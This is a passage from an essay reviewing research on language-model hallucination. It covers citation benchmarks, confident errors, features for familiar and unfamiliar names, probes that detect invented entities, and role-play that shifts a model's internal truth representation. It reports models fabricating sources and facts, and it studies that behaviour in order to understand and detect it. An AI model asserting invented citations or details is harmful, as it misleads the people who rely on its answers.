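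An automated judge then searched for each cited source and, where it could, read the full text. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source did not exist as cited or did not support what the model said about it. In programming, where models seldom cite anything, a whole answer counted as hallucinated if its code installed, imported or called something that does not exist. The table gives the rates for two leading models from late 2025. Stronger models have since replaced them.

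| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2, thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Everyday users would presumably see much lower rates, because Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions and had the judge apply a strict standard. Under its instructions for legal claims, for instance, a citation fails if any part of it is wrong, and a description fails if the source only partly supports it. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on about 93%.

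Failure rates depended heavily on the kind of detail being checked. On research questions without web search, the cited source failed the check for 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims, while what the model said about the source failed for 83.9%. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because titles recur across the web, while the finer points of a paper appear only in its full text. If they are right, invented articles like the fox article are less common than real articles with invented findings.

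Programming errors follow a similar pattern. Of 17 model configurations, 15 made fewer errors in Python than in any of the other three languages (R, Scala and Elixir). With thinking turned off, GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python answers and 62.0% of its Elixir ones. Python is by far the most widely used of the four, so the models' training data contains much more of it. However, these figures compare different groups of questions, and people may also ask for easier things in Python.

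A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues bears more directly on guessing and storytelling. They wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven sets. Two sets concerned real but obscure works of art and research papers, and two used the same templates for works and papers they had made up. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, who does not exist. The other three sets covered obscure or made-up topics in geography, history and science, such as the height of the non-existent Mount Everbriar.

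Models tended to decline questions about wholly fictitious works and papers but to give false details about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues think this is because fictitious items leave no consistent trace in the training data, whereas obscure real ones leave enough for a model to attempt an answer but too little for it to answer correctly.

This counts against a simple version of the claim that hallucinations cluster where confidence is low. A model has almost no information about the size of an imaginary painting, so its answers there should be the most arbitrary, but it tends not to give any. Models seem to invent answers most often when they recognise an item but don't know the detail asked for. Fan and colleagues did not measure confidence directly, so this is an inference from how rare the items are.

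The result also counts against free elaboration. A storyteller could say anything about a made-up painting with an evocative title, because no facts limit the description. These models behaved more like someone guessing in an exam, who would attempt the painting that probably has a size on record. The comparison isn't conclusive, though. Developers may have trained models to be wary of trick questions, which would stop a storyteller as readily as a guesser. The experiment also supplied the fictitious title, whereas the fox article's title came from the model itself, and a model that declines to describe someone else's invention could still produce its own.

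Fan and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at temperature one. The similar rates make sense because a model can still make up a reference at temperature zero. If "Osei" is the most probable surname, with a probability of only 0.04, the model will write it every time. Its answers will then agree with one another, so researchers can recognise a confabulation as arbitrary only if they leave some randomness in the sampling.

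### What models do when they do not know

Rarity explains which facts a model lacks, but not how the model responds when asked about them, which varies enormously between models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, built a benchmark to measure this difference. The benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. The model has no access to search and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

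The net score is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions, so declining costs nothing and an error cancels a correct answer. A separate hallucination rate gives the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + declined)

At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at its highest setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26% (28% in the firm's announcement; Artificial Analysis, 2025). Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers and Haiku about 22, even though Haiku got fewer than half as many right. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

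The lowest rate has since fallen considerably. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 at 17%. On the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised question set launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so one shouldn't read the results from the three dates as a single trend.

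A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate is not impressive by itself. But Carbon's two figures imply that it answers about 59 questions in 100 correctly and fewer than 5 wrongly, and declines or only partly answers the rest. It can evidently distinguish most questions it can answer correctly from most it can't, and holds back accordingly.

A model that lacks a fact may therefore invent one or say that it doesn't know, depending on its training and instructions. We would expect this if short invented answers are guesses. Training and instructions can also curb storytelling, but a prompt that asks for one exact fact and warns against error gives a model little encouragement to tell stories, and the models of 2025 still gave many wrong answers to such prompts.

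The benchmark covers only part of the problem. Its questions deliberately exclude publishing details such as page numbers, and each asks for a single fact that the model can decline to give. A model has no such opportunity in the middle of writing a reference. Fan and colleagues likewise found that models abstained far more on their short questions than in long answers.

As models learn to decline questions they are unsure about, a growing share of their remaining errors should be confident ones. There is good evidence that such errors exist.

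### Errors made with high certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases in which a model knows the answer to a question but gives a false one with high certainty. They used questions from two standard datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. To check that a model knew the answers, they asked it each question six times, once at temperature zero and five times with some randomness, and kept only the questions it got right every time.

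The researchers then asked the same questions in two different settings. In one, the user says they are working on a big school project and would like help with the tricky parts. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a hard test. Bob is the weaker student, half marks are enough to pass, and it is better to guess than to leave a blank. The researchers put several spelling mistakes in the text to induce errors.

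Simhi and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and the larger base model Gemma 2 27B. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token (after skipping filler such as "The answer is"), the probability gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were on the certain side of the threshold.

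The versions trained to follow instructions seemed to hallucinate with more certainty. For the base version of Mistral in the school-project setting, about 20% of hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. This agrees with earlier findings that a model's probabilities become less well calibrated in the later stages of training. Hallucinations in the 27B model were about as certain as those in the smaller model from the same family, and sometimes slightly more so.

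We should expect a few confident errors from any imperfect measure, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced them in both settings. They measured the overlap using the Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, if each setting produces 100 confident errors and 43 questions are in both sets, the similarity is 43/157, or 27%. For comparison, they drew 10,000 pairs of random sets of the same sizes from all the hallucinations. The table shows their results for TriviaQA, with the figure for random sets in brackets.

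| Model | First-token probability | Gap between top two tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27.4% (3.6%) | 18.3% (2.2%) | 16.7% (2.7%) |
| Mistral | 28.2% (5.1%) | 23.0% (5.0%) | 15.7% (3.9%) |
| Gemma | 23.0% (3.5%) | 17.2% (1.8%) | 14.3% (3.4%) |
| Llama, instruction-trained | 19.4% (7.3%) | 18.1% (6.6%) | 15.8% (4.0%) |
| Mistral, instruction-trained | 36.5% (8.0%) | 34.5% (7.2%) | 19.1% (7.3%) |
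| Gemma, instruction-trained | 35.7% (8.1%) | 32.0% (7.5%) | 27.0% (8.2%) |

On Natural Questions, the similarities ranged from 7.1% to 35.5%, again always above the random figure. The lowest was for Llama under semantic entropy, where the random figure was 3.0%. All the differences were statistically significant.

The confident errors are therefore not noise, but they are not a fixed list either, because most of them did not recur when the setting changed. If a model's certainty depends partly on the question, a question that produces a confident error in one setting will tend to produce one in another, so some recurrence is unsurprising and needs no special mechanism.

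Other features of the experiment make the headline figure less striking. An answer counts as "high certainty" if it is above the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. For the base version of Mistral in the school-project setting, that threshold was a probability of only 0.5. The probability of the first token may also overstate confidence in the whole answer. For example, a model may give a high probability to "John" as a novelist's first name but a low probability to any particular surname. All the models were small by current standards, and all the questions had short answers.

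A further problem with the Alice and Bob setting is that it asks the model to answer as Bob, a weaker student who needs only half marks. On the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, a wrong answer may be a good portrayal of Bob, and its high probability would reflect how well it suits him. That explanation doesn't work for the school project, where nobody has a reason to be wrong.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), dealt with the objection that the prompts had caused the errors. It sorted hallucinations by whether the model can give the right answer and by how certain the model is of the wrong one.

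| | The model can give the right answer | The model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **High certainty** | Certainty misalignment | Uninformed guess |
| **Low certainty** | Hesitation | Informed hedging |

The labels take some getting used to, since an "uninformed guess" is here an answer given with high certainty.

They tested the base versions of Llama, Mistral and the 9B Gemma with several more kinds of prompt. Some told the model to be truthful and accurate. Others resembled ordinary use, and human raters found them neutral. The models still gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the questions they had got right six times out of six. On TriviaQA, Gemma did so on 3.7% of questions with the realistic prompts and 4.2% with Alice and Bob, so the contrived setting added very little. Its effect was larger for Llama on Natural Questions, where the figures were 10.6% and 13.9%. In one case, Llama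 had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for responses that were "truthful and meticulously accurate".

The models made 9% to 43% of these errors with high certainty. To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones, where there was presumably no right answer to recover.

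Such errors are the closest thing so far to what Van Leeuwen calls a performance error, because the model has the correct answer, produces it reliably, and then slips. Nobody would call the Arctic fox an embellishment. People also forget familiar names when a question is worded unexpectedly, and we don't conclude that they lacked the belief. This weakens the objection that a factual belief ought to guide behaviour in every setting, whereas the model stopped answering "polar bear" when the wording changed.

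These errors are also a small share of the total. On Natural Questions, Llama got 7,038 questions right every time and 14,739 wrong every time. An error rate of 10.6% on the first group would be about 750 errors, or roughly 5% of the errors on both groups combined. On TriviaQA the share is about 10%. These estimates are rough because they combine results from different prompts, but they suggest that most false answers concern facts the model cannot produce at all.

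Invented specifics belong among those other answers, because by definition they have no basis in the training data, so the model cannot have known the true version and made a mistake. In *HACK*'s terms, the fox article could be an "uninformed guess" if the model gave it with high certainty, or "informed hedging" if it did not. Simhi and colleagues suggest that uninformed guesses may come from false information the model has memorised or from plausible content it has fabricated. A study would need to separate these two sources, because a memorised falsehood was invented by someone other than the model. Simhi and colleagues concentrate on known questions in both of their studies and leave that task to others.

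So a model can hallucinate without being unsure. But evidence from known questions cannot show whether a model can invent a reference from nothing and be sure of it. A high first-token probability would not be enough to show that it can, either. After a model writes "Hartley and", the next surname might be very probable because of a quirk in the training data, even though the choice of "Hartley" was nearly arbitrary.

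### Invented scripture

If hallucination actually resembled religious elaboration, models might hallucinate more about religion than about other topics. People embellish sacred stories, and a model trained on their writing could have learned to do the same. Alternatively, religious questions might follow the same pattern as any others, with few errors about famous passages and many about obscure ones.

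Researchers have built several tests of how models handle Islamic texts, where an invented quotation can cause serious offence or lead someone to follow a ruling that no authority gave. In 2025 Mubarak, Malhas, Mansour and colleagues described IslamicEval, a shared task (a competition in which many teams work on the same data) on hallucination in Islamic content. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports that it has 1,506 annotated answers. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) cites one entry, a three-stage system for detecting and correcting hallucinated Qur'an and hadith text. The hadith are reports of what Muhammad said and did.

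*From RAG to Agentic RAG* introduces a benchmark of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. Earlier tests mostly used multiple choice, which lets a model pick the right option without knowing the source. The new benchmark has models write their own answers, so it can measure how often they hallucinate and how often they decline to answer.

*Halluscoring 2026* (2026), another shared task, is the most useful for comparing subjects because it puts religious and secular questions in the same format. Each team's system receives a question in Arabic and a model's answer, decides whether the answer contains a hallucination, and then chooses the correct answer from six similar options. One part covers Islamic knowledge, and the other adds history, science and geography. The organisers consider Islamic questions particularly hard because an answer can be right on the main point but wrong about a verse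 number, a quotation or who said something.

That description would apply word for word to a legal brief or a zoology essay. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in research questions, where models often cited a real paper but misreported its contents. A verse number, much like a page number, is short, arbitrary and impossible to work out from the meaning of the verse, so a model is likely to guess it whatever the text is about.

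A team's score in such a competition measures how well its system detects false answers, not how often models produce them. To find out whether models invent more about religion, a researcher would have to compare error rates on religious and secular questions of equal obscurity. For instance, the researcher could match rarely quoted hadith with rarely quoted letters by minor poets, and well-known verses of scripture with well-known lines of Shakespeare. If only rarity matters, models should do equally well on both halves of each pair.

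The closest existing evidence favours rarity over subject as the explanation for hallucination. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions on the arts, geography, history, research and science, but not religion. They reported that hallucination did not seem to depend on the domain but differed markedly between obscure and fictitious items. In their longer conversations, hallucination rates differed widely between subjects, but web search nearly removed these differences for Claude Opus 4.5, whose rates on law, research and medicine went from 45–86% to 29–33%. The model seems to have lacked details of particular documents, and the subject to have mattered mainly because it determined which documents the model needed. Web search removed less of the difference for GPT-5.2, which Fan and colleagues attribute partly to the model's inability to open the PDF files in which most research appears.

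A higher rate for religion would also have ordinary explanations. Scripture has a distinctive style that is easy to imitate, and many hadith exist in several versions with slightly different wording. Sermons and websites paraphrase sacred texts freely and sometimes present the paraphrase as a quotation. A model could blend or repeat this material as it would any other data.

Even then, a misquoted verse would be an error about a text, and a model could invent a verse just as it invents an article about foxes. Anyone with a copy of the Qur'an can check what a given verse says, and believers are usually the first to do so. A worshipper who gives the wrong verse number has misremembered it and will accept correction after seeing the text. Jonathan Edwards's claim about God's anger was different because it added to the doctrine without misreporting any passage.

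## Whether a model's internal state separates invention from recall

A worshipper who misremembers a verse number usually can't tell the false memory from a true one. If the same is true of language models, a model's internal activity should look much the same whether it invents a page number or recalls one. If the activity differs, the model's internal state contains information that the page number has no source, and the model writes it anyway, which would make the comparison with false memory much weaker.

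Researchers would also have to show that the difference affects what the model does next, such as whether it answers at all. A measurable difference alone is compatible with a sincere mistake, as the brain-scan objection to Scott Alexander's essay showed. Even a difference that affects behavior may reflect only low confidence, which is common to guessing a birthday and making up a name in an improvised story.

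### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the token's activations. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to something recognisable, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds such directions automatically. It rewrites the activations x as

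x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b

where each d is the direction of one "feature", each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for an accurate reconstruction but penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the a's are zero for any given token. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

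Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

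The study compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known names and of unknown ones. For example, a feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.85. Each feature was ranked by its lowest score across the four subjects, so a feature specific to basketball would rank poorly. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the non-existent player Wilson Brown, on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and even on a misspelt "Michael Joordan".

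To find out whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues steered it by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model ran. They asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names. Normally it declined some of them, but with the unknown-name feature turned up, it declined nearly all, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer represent the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

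The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. When Gemma completes a fact about a song it knows, early heads gather the words of the title at its last token. Later heads copy attributes, such as the performer, from there to the place where the answer will appear. These later heads gave less weight to unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature lowered the weight even for known names, and turning up the known-name feature raised it.

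The model therefore uses this distinction, which exists before the training that teaches chatbots to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which would continue a sentence about Wilson Brown as readily as one about LeBron James. They think later training put the distinction to a new use.

The steering was strong, however, at about twice the size of the original activations, and its effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Whatever guided its refusals had only a slight effect on these answers.

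### How a familiar name lets an invention through

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, seems to contain a similar mechanism, which researchers have traced in more detail. When the model answers a user, a group of features that favour declining is active by default. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress that group, so the model answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the default and the model apologises. If researchers turn up the known-answer features, the model names a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

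The same error can happen without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked about a less prominent researcher, it replied that it could not name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the known-answer features, and suppressing those features made the model decline to name a paper.

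A model may invent details this way when it recognises a name that is common in its training data but has stored nothing that answers the question. Recognition switches off the refusal, and the model gives the most plausible continuation. In Karpathy's case, the answer had some inductive support because he works on the paper's subject, as Kraków does for a Polish physicist. If the user had asked for the first page number of one of his lesser-known papers, the model could have produced an arbitrary number such as 212 by the same process.

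The mechanism would also explain why the models Fan and colleagues tested tended to decline questions about made-up paintings but gave false details about obscure real ones. Explaining the fox article requires a further assumption, because the student named a topic but no author. Urban foxes are a familiar subject, so the topic may have suppressed the refusal before the model had to supply any names. Testing this guess would require tracing such an answer.

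This gives the error view a mechanism that can malfunction, which Kalai's theorem could not. The default refusal holds back answers about unfamiliar subjects, and it failed with Karpathy because familiarity is an unreliable sign of knowledge. People make a similar mistake when they are sure they know an actor's name and then produce the wrong one. But the refusal comes from the later training that made the model a chatbot. When researchers had the same model continue a sentence about Michael Batkin's sport, it wrote "Pickleball", and no mechanism for withholding answers had failed. Whether the invention is a performance error still depends on whether the model's competence is continuing text or answering truthfully.

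The mechanism also controls only *whether* the model answers. Guessing and storytelling differ in how the content arises and what status it has, so finding that refusal is switched off doesn't show which of the two is happening.

The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete too. The researchers often had to change features by far more than they vary naturally, and turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The account still supports the main claim of Ferrando and colleagues in a different family of models. But all these models date from 2024, and the best current models decline a much larger share of the questions they can't answer, so their refusals may depend on more than whether a name is familiar.

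More recent work suggests there may be no single internal mark of a hallucination. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports two features that accompany wrong numbers and two others that accompany the replacement of one person or thing with another. A wrong birthplace and an invented page number could therefore arise in different ways, even within one answer.

### Reading inventions as the model writes them

In the experiments on Gemma, the researchers supplied the unfamiliar names, but the model itself wrote "Hartley and Osei". To study cases like this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a model's activations have some property. The most common kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

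Early probes gave modest results. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), a probe was at most about 70% accurate at predicting whether a model's answer would be truthful. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues found that signs of truthfulness are concentrated in the tokens that carry the answer, which suggested that probes should target those tokens.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on whole essays containing many names, dates and citations. They had models answer thousands of prompts, including some that asked for references and legal cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each person, place, date or source in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. The labels are rough, and a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted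 errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling method caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the correct details.

The table compares two kinds of probe with three measures of uncertainty on Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen hallucinated item higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Perplexity" is high when the model gave its own words a low probability, and "token entropy" is high when many next tokens were plausible. The adapted probe also makes small changes to the model to improve detection.

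| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Adapted probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The researchers had kept both the medical and the mathematical question collections out of training, so the results on them suggest that the probes transfer fairly well to new sets of questions. The probes transfer better from long answers to trivia than the reverse. On trivia, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on trivia, but on long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers. The probes' advantage over uncertainty measures was smaller for the 8B version of Llama, where token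 entropy beat the simple probe on trivia.

In long answers, the activations contain information about invention that the spread of the model's answers does not capture. The probe may still be measuring confidence, only better than semantic entropy does, because a probe trained on labelled examples can combine many clues, including how rare a name is and whether the token belongs to a citation.

Another result from Obeso and colleagues makes it doubtful that the probes detect a state of inventing. They took adapted probes trained on one model and had that model read text written by another. The scores usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, from which they infer that the probes have mostly learned signs of factuality common to different models. Suppose a second model reads the fox reference and its probe flags "Osei". The second model invented nothing, so its activations cannot contain the state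 that produced the invention. Its probe is probably detecting that the reference is unfamiliar. If that works nearly as well as probing the model that wrote the text, most of what a probe detects in the writing model may be unfamiliarity too.

The probes are far from reliable. The best one caught 72% of the hallucinated details in long factual answers when set to wrongly flag 10% of correct details. Among 1,000 details, 200 of them invented, it would catch about 145 of the inventions and wrongly flag 80 correct details. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as a probe's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were right more often, but a worthwhile reduction in hallucination also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

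van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, looked at attention heads instead. For each head he measured how far its weights depart from an even spread over the preceding tokens:

D = ln T − H

where T is the number of tokens and H is the entropy of the weights. With eight tokens, a head that weights them all equally has a D of 0, and one that puts all its weight on a single token has a D of ln 8, or about 2.08. A probe then predicted from the average D of every head whether the answer was right. On three small models its AUC was 0.89 to 0.91 for questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, 0.84 to 0.85 for trivia, 0.78 to 0.80 for questions that need several steps, and 0.77 to 0.95 for arithmetic problems.

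Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to involve extremely concentrated attention, although one might expect a model that lacks an answer to spread its attention evenly. On trivia, the probe reached an AUC of 0.77 using only the tokens of the question, before the model had written anything, compared with 0.87 using the answer. Part of the difference between recall and invention therefore exists before the model invents any detail, which fits a mechanism that responds to the names in the question.

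van Dijk trained and tested each probe within a single dataset and left transfer to future work. There is some reason to expect trouble. No attention head was useful in all four datasets, and none was useful in all three models. He notes that probes on ordinary activations also tend to learn correlations specific to one task.

### What a truth probe has learned

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones will use anything that distinguishes the two groups in its training examples. If all the true statements happened to be widely believed, the probe might learn to detect popularity, and nobody would notice until someone tested it on a true statement that few people believe. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann, who also proposed the standards for belief-like representations, argued that methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations can fail for this reason when the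 material differs from the examples used to develop them.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They recorded the model's activations on both "Yes" and "No", and trained a probe to identify the factual answer. They summarised the result with a margin, the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all the questions. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 on the question about sound, that question adds 3 to the margin.

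The margin was strongly positive at first. It turned negative after Gemma was told that it was "opposite day" and given a couple of examples of reversed answers, so the probe now rated false answers as more factual than true ones. The prompt surely hadn't erased Gemma's knowledge of facts such as that space is silent. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer that the context calls for, which is usually the true one.

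Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions to get a direction that marks the true answer in either setting. They then used this probe to test what happens when the model plays a role.

### Role-play and fiction inside the model

In two tests, the researchers replayed a conversation that Gemma had not written as though it had, then asked it questions. In the first conversation, a chatbot gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. In the second, a chatbot starts by describing the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly, counting a denial of consciousness as correct.

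| Questions | No earlier text | After opposite-day instructions | After the relevant conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The probe followed the same pattern. The margin for general facts stayed about the same through both conversations, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. The same happened when the researchers held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. With a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the representation switched back and forth as the model took each side.

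When Gemma switches sides with each change of speaker, Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that it is acting a part rather than changing its beliefs. The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor playing Macbeth still knows whether he has killed the king, while the only indicator of truth the researchers found in Gemma followed the role. Either Gemma has no separate representation of what is true while it plays the part, or it has one that this probe does not detect.

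Explicit fiction changed the model's representations of the relevant questions much less than role-played conversations did. The representations barely moved after the model appeared to have written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model of the same name becoming conscious. Van Leeuwen's theory similarly holds that people can imagine something without changing their factual beliefs, as when a novelist writes about people living in the sun but still believes that nobody lives there.

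So the model distinguishes to some extent between what a story contains and what is true. But the test used questions that a user asked after the story had ended, and it did not examine activations while the model was writing the story. It therefore can't show whether the model represents an invented detail differently when writing it as fiction.

A chatbot that invents a reference is closer to the role-played conversations than to the story, because it answers as an assistant and nobody has said the content is fictional. If its representation of truth follows its role, it might represent "Hartley and Osei" as factual merely because the assistant is asserting it. Yet the probes of Obeso and colleagues flag many such names. Most likely, the two findings differ because the probes measure different things. An unfamiliar name can still fit the assistant's role, so a probe for unsupported names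 might flag it while a probe for the expected answer does not.

Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations, and the changes were largest in the largest model, weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and very small in the 4B version. In Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, they could repeat only the opposite-day result, because the model did not answer the subtler questions reliably even at the start. They also found that steering the same direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Autoencoder features like those of Ferrando and colleagues are interpreted on the assumption that a feature means the same thing throughout a text, but a known-name feature may no longer mark knowledge after fifty turns of role-play.

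### Recall, hallucination and requested fiction

An experiment to separate attitude from confidence would have to compare facts a model recalls, claims it hallucinates, and details the same model makes up because a user has asked for a story. For example, the model could give the birthday of a chemist it has learned about, guess the birthday of one it hasn't, and choose a birthday for a lighthouse keeper in a story. Researchers would train a probe to distinguish the recalled birthdays from the fictional ones, then check how it classifies the guesses.

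The examples used to train the probe must be matched for confidence. Recalled facts usually have a high probability and story details a low one, so a probe trained on unmatched examples would learn to detect probability. It would then classify most guessed birthdays as fiction, whatever the model's internal state. Every group has examples that make matching possible. Models give some correct answers only four times in ten, and Simhi and colleagues collected false answers that models give with high certainty. A prompt can make a story detail more probable by narrowing the options, for example by requiring a keeper born on the last day of February in a year that is not a leap year.

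A second problem is that the word "story" in the prompt affects the activations, so a probe could succeed by detecting the genre. To rule this out, the stories should also contain real facts, such as a keeper remarking that Paris is the capital of France. A probe that detects genre would classify both this fact and the keeper's birthday as fiction, whereas one that detects whether each detail is invented should separate them.

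If hallucinated birthdays looked like correct ones of equal confidence, that would favour the view that they are errors, or at least that the model produces them in the same way as answers. If they looked more like the keeper's birthday, that would favour elaboration. If no probe could separate recall from fiction once confidence and genre were matched, the case for attributing any attitude to the model would be weaker, although a failed search might only mean that the distinction is not a simple direction.

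*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, by Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), may be the nearest published comparison. They gave 21 open models true, false, fictional and synthetic statements. A fictional example places Bikini Bottom, the city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, in the Pacific Ocean. A synthetic example places "Norminsk" in "Jamoates", neither of which exists even in fiction.

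To invent such names, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) splits real names into short runs of letters and builds new names based on how often one run follows another, which yields cities such as "Staakess". *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks its invented places against a geographical database and the web, but concedes that nobody can guarantee they are absent from training data that the public cannot inspect.

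Dies and colleagues tested how easily fictional and synthetic statements disturb a model's judgement of real facts. In one test, they trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with either the fictional or the synthetic statements counted as true. In the other, they put 100 statements of one kind in the prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. They measured the share of previously accepted facts that the model no longer accepted. If it accepted 200 facts at first and no longer accepted 110 of them, the rate would be 0.55.

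Synthetic statements generally did more damage than fictional ones, and in the prompting version the rate was often above 0.5. Models therefore treat well-known fiction differently from claims about names absent from their training data. Familiarity could easily explain this difference, as it did for LeBron James and Wilson Brown, because a model can recall Bikini Bottom just as it can recall Sherlock Holmes's address. A story improvised on request would contain unfamiliar details, much like a synthetic statement or a hallucination. Improvised stories and hallucinations, the two groups that most need comparing, would therefore both be unfamiliar.

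The researchers also did not match the groups for confidence, and they supplied every statement themselves. A model that reads about Norminsk is therefore evaluating someone else's invention, as it would be if the student had typed in the fox reference and asked whether it was real.

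## Whether invented details go on to behave like beliefs

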